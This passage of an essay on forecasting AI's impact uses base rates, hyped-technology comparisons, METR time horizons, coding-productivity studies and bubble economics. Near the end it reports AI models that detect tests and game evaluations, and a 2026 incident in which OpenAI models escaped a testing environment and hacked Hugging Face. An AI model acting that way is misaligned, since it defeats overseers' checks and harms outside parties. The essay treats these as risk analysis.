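The starting assumption matters even more than the count. Before the first case, the rule treats every possible rate of winters as equally likely. After two cases, the 90% range for the true rate is still roughly 37% to 98%. A forecaster who started with the belief that only one boom in ten ends in a winter, and gave it the weight of ten past cases, would get (2 + 1)/(2 + 10), or 25%.

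Changing the unit to years has a similar effect. Two winters began in the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, so the rule gives about a 4% chance of a new one starting in any given year and about a one-in-three chance of one starting within ten years.

The rule also depends on the cases being alike, and these have little in common beyond the field and its name. Programmers wrote the rules for expert systems by hand, whereas today's models learn from data. In 1966 and 1973 governments paid for much of the research, so one critical report could badly damage the field. Companies and their investors now pay for most of it, so a fall in share prices might cut off funding, but no committee could.

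A winter also doesn't mean that the technology has failed for good, since machine translation and neural networks both came back. No earlier boom produced human-level AI, so the chance that the current one will depends on how many earlier booms we count as attempts. If we count five, Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or 14%. If we count two, it gives 25%. But if Muehlhauser is right that the 1980s boom was about narrow commercial programs, only the first generation of researchers was really trying to build human-level AI, and counting that single attempt gives 33%.

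## Does today's AI belong in this class, and how much should that count?

Virtual reality and the internet were both heavily hyped, so the amount of hype around AI doesn't show which it resembles more. Features of the technology itself are a better guide, provided people could see the same features in earlier technologies before knowing how they would turn out.

### Six features that were visible early

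The earlier cases suggest six things to look for: a working product, measured improvement, use without a subsidy, falling cost, known physical limits, and dependence on other changes. The table scores seven technologies, each at a time when people still disagreed about its future, and AI as of late 2026. The scores are judgements, and a critic could reasonably change several.

| Technology | Working product | Measured improvement | Use without subsidy | Falling cost | Known physical limit | Other changes needed |
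|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 1880 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Distance | Exchanges, other subscribers |
| Internet, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Slow connections | Safe payments, useful websites |
| Solar power, 2009 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Darkness | Storage, bigger grids |
| Nuclear power, 1970 | Yes | In size, not cost | No | No | None that mattered | Few |
| Molecular nanotechnology, 2000 | No | No | No | No | Unknown | New chemistry |
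| Virtual reality, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Motion sickness | Games, friends with headsets |
| Blockchain for business, 2018 | Yes | Little | Mostly trials | Unclear | Slower than a database | Cooperation between rivals |
| AI, late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Chips and electricity | Human review, reorganised work |

Having a working product does very little to distinguish AI from the hyped technologies that fell short, because only molecular nanotechnology lacked one. Falling cost isn't a much better way to tell them apart, as headsets and the telephone show.

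Unsubsidized use is more informative. Telephone subscribers and most internet users paid for what they used, whereas Meta spent far more on headsets than buyers paid for them. Solar power is the exception, because Germany and other countries guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which increased production and made panels cheaper until many projects no longer needed the guarantees.

Nuclear power needed fewer other changes than anything else in the table, since utilities could connect a reactor to the grid they already had. Cost was the main obstacle for both nuclear and solar power, but it rose for nuclear and fell for solar. Headsets got cheaper, but they remained uncomfortable and most people had no daily use for them. A forecaster therefore learns most by working out what is holding a technology back and checking whether that obstacle is shrinking.

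Seven cases can't support anything stronger than a checklist, because six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations and anyone choosing the features today knows how the cases ended.

AI has working products, and the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen steeply. It only partly passes the subsidy test, because customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 but most ChatGPT users pay nothing. On physical limits, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That would be about 3% of the electricity the world generates today. Developers also have to wait for grid connections and permits, but these delays limit the speed of AI's growth more than its eventual extent. It is harder to judge whether AI is improving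 quickly and how much else has to change before it is useful.

### How fast AI is improving

Standard tests measure AI's progress only for a while, because the best models soon score close to the maximum. Researchers then call the test *saturated*. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. The best models have since passed 90%, and reviewers estimated that about 6% of the questions contained errors, so the test can hardly distinguish a good model from a better one.

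METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to avoid this ceiling by rating tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the test tasks that take people two hours, but it might not be able to do half of all two-hour jobs in an office.

By METR's figures, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is nearly eight doublings in 35 months, or about one every four and a half months. By May 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks too, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

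A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of METR's curve less impressive, but it doesn't weaken the later part, in which horizons grew from half an hour to many hours.

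*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

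The likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds, which is easy to arrange if a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. It is much harder if success means choosing a good research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right.

Tests also tend to be tidier than work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and argues that models can handle only much shorter tasks in practice than in tests. He finds that the length of research task OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time in its internal results grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than implied by METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Four months is a short period, and Naam has little comparable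 data from Anthropic. But his evidence concerns work that somebody needed done, so it is more relevant to the economy than a test score.

METR has itself examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

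Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The report is still more cautious than Anthropic's employees, some of whom guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave those guesses very little weight, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a computer to run it.

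### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is the best place to look for AI's effect on output, since programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would already be using AI.

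The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and his co-authors attribute the pattern to weak links, the steps in the work that AI has sped up much less. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release. The researchers estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all.

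A simplified version of their model shows how severe this limit is. Suppose finished software *Y* depends equally on code *C* and human review *H*, which both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is:

*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and people do the same amount of reviewing, output rises by 21%. If the supply of code becomes unlimited, *C*⁻³ shrinks to zero and output rises by only 26%. To raise output further, developers would have to use AI for reviewing as well.

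Even the extra releases may not be getting people to use more new apps. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that releases of new apps had risen since mid-2025, though barely in one of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be saving a lot of money.

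Another study found an even smaller effect from less capable tools. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code. They estimated that AI writes 29% of the functions (small units of a program) that American developers produce in the language Python. According to the summary of their published data, this raised output by 3.6%. The study came out in January 2026, so it provides little evidence about the agents released since.

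Wang and Chen review experiments outside programming in which AI helped people write faster and better and made customer-support staff, especially beginners, more productive. It also made people worse at tasks just beyond its abilities. Most estimates of the gain on individual tasks fall between 15% and 50%, but in a randomised trial in 2025, AI made experienced programmers 19% slower.

Few of these gains have shown up in company profits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of organisations reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. That share could stay flat even if gains grew, because a firm whose gain rose from 1% to 10% of profit would count the same in both years. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with claims that AI has already transformed business.

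This combination of heavy use and small measured gains resembles factory electrification around 1900, when owners had bought motors but hadn't yet rebuilt their factories. It would also fit a technology that never gets past its bottleneck. If the comparison with electrification is right, the gap between commits and releases should narrow as developers reorganise their work and agents do more of the reviewing. If it is still as wide after several more generations of tools, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

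### Is there an AI bubble?

None of this evidence settles whether AI companies are overpriced. A share is worth the profits its owner can expect, discounted for delay and risk, and a bubble is the part of the price above that. Nobody can measure any bubble in AI shares directly, because AI's future profits are unknown.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions offer an indirect test. In 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant, writing for *Wired*, asked Goldfarb to score AI on their scale from 0 to 8, and Goldfarb gave it an 8. AI clearly met the conditions of uncertainty and a persuasive story, but ordinary investors had few ways to bet on it directly. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so they mostly had to buy shares in suppliers such as Nvidia or conglomerates such as Microsoft. Goldfarb had earlier told Maryland Today that Ford's shares were a poor way to bet on electric cars because Ford also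 made so much else. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in late 2026 gave investors a more direct bet, so AI fits the conditions better now than when Goldfarb scored it.

The closest matches in Goldfarb and Kirsch's data were aviation and broadcast radio. Both produced bubbles that burst in 1929, and both changed how people live. A score of 8 is therefore some evidence that shareholders will lose money, but it has little bearing on whether AI will transform society.

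Wang and Chen argue that "AI" is too broad a category to call a bubble or not. Chip makers already have large revenues. Nvidia, the biggest, took in $81.6 billion in one quarter of early 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres. But many firms that sell applications built on other companies' models have little to stop their customers from leaving. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They propose several statistical tests but don't run them, so their conclusion is an informed judgement.

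Their most useful tool is a payback condition. Each year, AI revenue has to cover the equipment's loss of value, the running costs and a return for investors. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years, cost $10 billion a year to run and have to earn investors 10% a year. It needs $40 billion a year in revenue, made up of $20 billion for the equipment's loss of value, $10 billion for running costs and $10 billion for investors. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, it needs about $53 billion a year.

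Goldman Sachs expects AI-related capital spending of about $765 billion in 2026. Spread over five years, that one year's spending comes to $153 billion annually, excluding electricity. That is more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue at their recent rates. Some of the equipment also serves search engines, advertising and other cloud customers, and AI revenue has been growing very quickly. But investors who pay today's prices are betting that the growth will continue.

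They could lose that bet even if AI did everything its promoters promised. Suppose AI saves its customers $1 trillion a year, and investors expect AI companies to keep $200 billion of this as profit. If several companies sell equally good models, each has to cut prices to keep its customers, and the industry's profit might be only $50 billion. Shares priced on the expected $200 billion would lose about three-quarters of their value, while customers would still get the full saving.

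Investors can also pay for the right equipment too early. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, but other companies used the cable to carry growing internet traffic. AI's investors may leave behind less that is useful, because cable lasts for decades and an AI chip may be obsolete in a few years.

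In October 2025, 54% of fund managers told Bank of America that AI shares were in a bubble and 38% said they weren't, according to *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, an essay on the EA Forum. The economist Storm argued in a 2025 working paper that generative AI had peaked and that its bubble was "about to burst". By late 2026 models had clearly kept improving and the crash hadn't come, though he could still be right about prices.

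Goldfarb thinks bubbles burst when events settle the uncertainty behind them. For example, online retailers' results for Christmas 1999 showed that many struggled to deliver goods at a profit. For AI, the equivalent might be a year in which a large developer can't raise enough money to pay for the computing it has ordered.

### The dispute over the outside view

Some critics think putting AI into a class is misleading. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that people use the phrase "outside view" for a mix of methods, including analogies, deference to experts, extrapolated trends and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The research that supports reference classes doesn't support the other methods, but he thinks it has led people to trust them more.

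Kokotajlo's standard is that a reference class needs a fair number of cases that closely resemble each other. His example of someone using reference classes properly is Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who used four to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. They included ambitious goals of scientific fields and famous mathematical conjectures. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, before considering any details of how AI was progressing.

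Reviewers of Kokotajlo's essay defended the phrase "outside view". One argued that outside-view methods are for finding patterns and inside-view methods are for finding mechanisms, and that it helps to know which kind of argument someone is making. Another had often made better predictions by remembering to take the outside view, and thought people should simply say what they meant by it. Kokotajlo called this moderate position sensible but kept his own.

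The best defence of a simple base rate is that it leaves less room for wishful thinking. Someone who builds a detailed model of AI progress can adjust its assumptions until the answer looks right, often without realising it. Kokotajlo's later work illustrates the risk, because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, one of the detailed forecasts that Naam says predict faster progress than has occurred. But a base rate protects against bias only if the forecaster didn't pick the reference class to get a particular answer, as both sides tend to do in reference class tennis.

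Fisher and Severini trace the choice to beliefs about three questions that no test of current AI can settle: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. On the last question, progress accelerates if new ideas remove bottlenecks faster than bottlenecks appear, stays steady if the two rates match, and stagnates if bottlenecks appear faster. The GitHub study is a small example of bottlenecks outpacing new ideas, while METR's report on Anthropic suggests acceleration at one company, but neither shows what will happen to technology as a whole.

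Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AI to transform society carry a heavy burden of proof, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. If the answers are independent and each has a 70% chance of being favourable, the chance that all three are favourable is about 34%. This argument is strongest against people who say that a transformation is certain, and weaker against more limited claims. AI could raise productivity across the economy without being intelligent in the philosopher's sense, and without technology in general speeding up.

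Asking experts doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a class. Fisher and Severini point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys in which about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised. People who attend a conference on human-level AI probably took the idea seriously before anyone asked them when it would arrive.

### Weighing several classes

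A forecaster who can't decide between two classes can take a weighted average of their rates. Assume that a measurable effect on the whole economy comes from 10% of heralded technologies and from 60% of technologies that already have many uses and millions of regular users. If the forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to behave like either class, the chance that AI will have such an effect is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%. If they give the first class 80% of the weight and the second 20%, the chance is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

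Weights don't end the argument about classes, but they make it easier to see what people disagree about. A critic can ask why the first class gets 80% of the weight and what evidence would reduce it. Weights can still be manipulated. Someone who adds a third class with a success rate of zero, such as failed prophecies of a new age, and weights all three equally will get 23% instead of 35%.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If they put AI in the more successful class because it has millions of users, they can't then raise the result again for the same reason. They can still use evidence that didn't affect the weights, such as a change in the gap between commits and releases.

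The answer also depends on what is being forecast. The next table applies the same two sets of weights to three outcomes. All the rates are assumptions, although the 40% falls within the earlier estimates for widespread adoption, and the first 10% within those for transforming society.

| Outcome | Heralded technologies | Widely used, many purposes | Equal weights | 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
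| Widespread adoption | 40% | 95% | 68% | 51% |
| Measurable effect on the whole economy within 20 years | 10% | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| Transformative AI, comparable to the industrial revolution, by 2040 | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The base rate no longer matters much for predicting widespread adoption, because people can count AI's users directly. Hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot every week, which meets the standard for individuals, though only about a fifth of American firms use AI.

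Past cases are most useful for forecasting AI's effect on the whole economy. Several are reasonably similar to AI, including factory electricity, computers and the internet, and they show that large effects happen but can take decades. On the six features, AI looks more like the internet in 1995 than like virtual reality in 2016, so the second class deserves more than half the weight. Giving it 60% produces a probability of 40%. The weak results on releases and profits are a reason not to go much higher yet.

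The record of hyped technologies is least informative about transformative AI by 2040, the claim sceptics most want to refute with it. The industrial revolution is comparable to perhaps one other event, the start of farming, so there is no real class from which to take a rate, and the 1% and 10% in the table are little more than guesses. A low starting estimate is still sensible for such an extreme event with a deadline. But defending 1% against 10% or 50% requires arguments about AI itself, including whether models will learn to do tasks that nobody can check automatically and whether AI research will keep speeding up.

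## Does discounting the hype lower or raise estimates of AI risk?

AI that falls short of its promoters' promises can still do harm, especially if people trust it too much. A forecaster who doubts those promises therefore can't assume that the risk is lower, and has to estimate it both for weaker AI and for AI that is as capable as promised.

The total risk is the sum of two parts. One is the chance that AI becomes as capable as promised, multiplied by the risk if it does. The other is the chance that it falls short, multiplied by the risk in that case. The table uses entirely made-up inputs to work this out for the risk of a disaster that kills at least a million people.

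| Chance that AI becomes as capable as promised | Risk if it does | Risk if it falls short | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 6.0% |

If capable AI carries a 10% risk and weaker AI a 1% risk, cutting the chance of capable AI from 50% to 20% lowers the total risk from 5.5% to 2.8%. If the forecaster also raises the risk from weaker AI to 5%, the total becomes 6%. It ends up above the original 5.5% only because of the higher estimate for weaker AI. A forecaster who had used 5% from the start would have seen the total fall from 7.5% to 6%.

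Discounting the hype therefore lowers the total risk estimate as long as capable AI is more dangerous than weaker AI, unless the reasons for the discount also change the other numbers. In this example, the total exceeds 5.5% only if the forecaster raises the estimated risk from weaker AI above about 4.4%.

The estimate also depends on which harms the forecaster counts. Weaker AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, so forecasters who count only extinction can lower their risk estimate by almost the same proportion as they lower the chance of capable AI. Those who count wrongful arrests and missed diagnoses may find that weaker AI causes most of the harm.

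### Slow adoption and time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons for a lower estimate in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think decades will pass before new AI methods have large effects on society, because companies first have to build products and people then have to change how they work. For example, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to stop improving, and they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

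In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developing them took more than two decades because developers had to limit the risk of crashes.

During such a delay, regulators and engineers could add audits, automatic shut-offs and limits on what each system can access. Narayanan and Kapoor also think dangerous systems would fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave a similar system control of a factory.

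This is an argument for lowering the 10% risk from capable AI in the two-part calculation, not the 50% chance that AI becomes as capable as promised. If slow adoption cut that risk to 4% and the 50% stayed the same, the total would fall from 5.5% to 2.5%.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim of slow adoption. Relying on early failures is also a problem, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every early trial. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Nobody knows whether detection will improve faster than deception.

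Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the matter. But before those measurements, 2% was the right figure to plan with. Uncertainty about a risk is a good reason to fund research, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero in the meantime.

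### Are the warnings themselves hype?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts promoters' inflated claims but presents the promised benefits as threats. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar criticism. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender calls "doomerism" another kind of AI hype, because warning that a system could kill everyone also means claiming that it is very powerful.

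In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna describe a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will bring catastrophe. The answers reportedly ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such figures come from fantasy rather than data, and that they distract politicians from people AI has already harmed. The wide range supports their claim that the figures aren't based on data, but that criticism applies to the answer of 0 as much as to the answer of 90%.

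Warnings about AI can also be good for business. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists who claim to be protecting humanity's long-term future can present an extreme gamble as a moral duty. In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, Bender and Hanna write that people who really cared about humanity's future would campaign to cut carbon emissions rather than rush to build larger models that use more energy.

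This suspicion fits AI companies better than it fits many others who warn about AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticise a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Sanders has no AI product to sell, and in 2023 Tegmark's institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have slowed the leading companies. Hanna also told KQED that the lead author of *AI 2027* works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024, before publishing it.

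Campaigners benefit from alarming claims, which attract donations and attention. But a motive for giving a warning doesn't show that the warning is false. A forecaster who took the 10% estimate from AI executives and then stopped trusting them would no longer have a reason to believe 10%, but wouldn't have gained a reason to believe 1%.

### Harm from AI that doesn't work

Raji and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, used case studies to argue that AI systems already in use often don't work. They complained that scholars and policymakers tend to assume the systems work, even when discussing their dangers. Some systems couldn't have worked, because the task they were built for was impossible. Thais gives the example of software that supposedly uses people's voices or physical features to predict whether they are criminals.

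The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting the illness from its treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why adoption is slow where safety matters, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool before outside researchers showed how badly it worked.

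In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Software had searched 49 million photographs and matched his driving licence photo to a picture of a thief. Bender and Hanna write that the detectives didn't acknowledge the mistake until he held the thief's picture next to his face.

Governments have made similar mistakes with money. According to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, one American state wrongly collected $21 million from residents, and Australia's "robodebt" scheme wrongly took A$721 million from citizens between 2016 and 2020. Robodebt crudely averaged people's annual income, so it is better evidence of the danger of trusting a computer's answer than of the danger of AI.

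Companies now admit that AI fails. *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes the software company Palantir as saying that AI systems "can and do fail in many different ways", causing real harm. It also quotes the American bank PNC's warning that people may sometimes notice bad data better than automated tools do. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in their annual reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, so PNC's warning is weak evidence that such failures are common.

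Counts of incidents are also hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the increase as a sign that developers are releasing AI faster than anyone can make it safe. But ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold between late 2023 and late 2025, while incidents grew less than two and a half times. The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* claims that organisations consistently use AI in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse, but it argues from examples, which can't show how often AI does harm.

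Buyers who believe exaggerated claims about AI will use it where they shouldn't, so a forecaster who thinks AI is oversold should expect more of the resulting harm than one who takes the promoters at their word. Agents are a particular worry because they act with less supervision. An agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. A buyer who has seen it do five steps perfectly in a demonstration might not realise this.

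These cases are serious, but none comes close to killing a million people. To justify a 5% risk from weaker AI, someone would have to expect institutions to rely on it for things like power grids or weapons. The closest precedent may be the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when automated trading probably helped wipe about $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. Prices mostly recovered the same day, and regulators added new rules for halting trading.

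### Races and false reassurance

Inflated expectations can also make developers take more risks. Suppose a company thinks that skipping three months of safety tests would raise its chance of winning the AI market by five percentage points, and that the resulting accidents would cost it $10 billion on average. If it expects the market to be worth $1 trillion, skipping the tests gains it $50 billion on average before accident costs, so it skips them. At an expected $100 billion, the gain is only $5 billion, and it runs the tests. The company acts on its forecast, so hype can lead it to skip the tests even if the market turns out to be worth far less.

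Governments can race over a mistaken belief too. In the late 1950s, many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. According to an extract from *The AI Con* in Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, early AI researchers exploited the same rivalry by seeking defence funding with huge claims and little evidence.

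Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies in many industries, including steamboats and meatpacking, have raced to cut corners on safety, and that regulation can stop them by making them pay for the harm they cause. They see less reason for countries to race, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They compare AI to nuclear power, which produced a public backlash but no arms race, unlike nuclear weapons. However, their analysis excludes military AI, where governments have the most reason to race.

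Too much scepticism is also dangerous if it leads people to stop preparing for capable AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Premature verdicts that a technology has failed can appeal for the same reason. Thais cites a 2022 conclusion that self-driving cars were "going nowhere", which Waymo has since proved wrong. City officials who believed that conclusion would have seen no need to write rules for driverless taxis.

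If governments abandon their precautions during a slump and progress then resumes, capable AI will be more dangerous than if they had kept them. The forecaster in this example puts the chance of capable AI at 20% and the risk from weaker AI at 1%. If neglect raised the risk from capable AI from 10% to 24%, the total risk would be 5.6%, slightly more than before the forecaster discounted the hype. A widespread belief that AI was only hype could cause this neglect, although one forecaster's scepticism can't.

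### Do benefits and dangers fall short together?

The abundance promised from nanotechnology and the feared grey goo both depended on molecular assemblers, which nobody built, so neither arrived. Nuclear power also fell far short of its forecasts, but nuclear weapons worked, and the world had about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. A power station has to run for decades and compete with coal on price, while a bomb has to work only once, and governments will pay almost anything for one. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the weapons came first, so nobody in 1954 had to forecast whether they would work.

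Cryptocurrency may be a closer match. It failed as everyday money but was very useful to criminals who lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that these criminals collected more than $1 billion in 2023.

A technology can create a danger without delivering its promised benefit if the danger requires less from it than the benefit does. Suppose an AI system succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a task. It would be useless for preparing customers' bills, but if it tried to break into 300 computer networks, it would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one. The table applies this reasoning to four dangers of AI, though the entries are judgements.

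| Danger | What AI would have to do | Effect of discounting the hype |
|---|---|---|
| AI that nobody can control | Plan and act better than people over long periods | Lowers the estimate |
| Mass unemployment | Do most jobs reliably and cheaply | Lowers the estimate |
| Attacks on computer networks | Succeed occasionally | Changes it little |
| Wrongful arrests and missed diagnoses | Nothing well, if buyers trust it | Raises the estimate |

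In 2026 several AI developers reported that their systems had reached outside computers without permission. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*). According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and OpenAI didn't notice for several days.

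Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls it ridiculous to dismiss the attack as a marketing stunt, as some people did. He doubts any publicity could be worth the risk of having a model that OpenAI can't control and that might attack other companies. Other skeptics objected that software has no intentions. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in whether or not they are right, and even though OpenAI was responsible for leaving the models unattended.

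The attack fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks will come mainly from its use in the economy. The models did their damage during a test, so slow adoption by businesses would have given no protection. But the attack also supports their warning that restricting what models can do might leave defenders without help. Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because it couldn't use the leading American ones.

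In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control so completely that people would have no clear way to regain it. The July attack doesn't clearly contradict this, since people stopped it, but it does show that AI can be dangerous long before it transforms the economy.

The two-part calculation leaves this out because it treats all AI that falls short of the promises as equally weak. A forecaster could split the 80% chance of falling short in half. In one half, AI is weak at everything and carries a 0.5% risk. In the other, it does little for the economy but is very good at breaking into computers, and carries a 6% risk. With the 20% chance of capable AI unchanged, the total is 4.6% instead of 2.8%. But 6% is probably too high for a disaster that kills a million people, because no cyberattack so far has come close to that. If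 that risk is 2% instead, the total is 3%.
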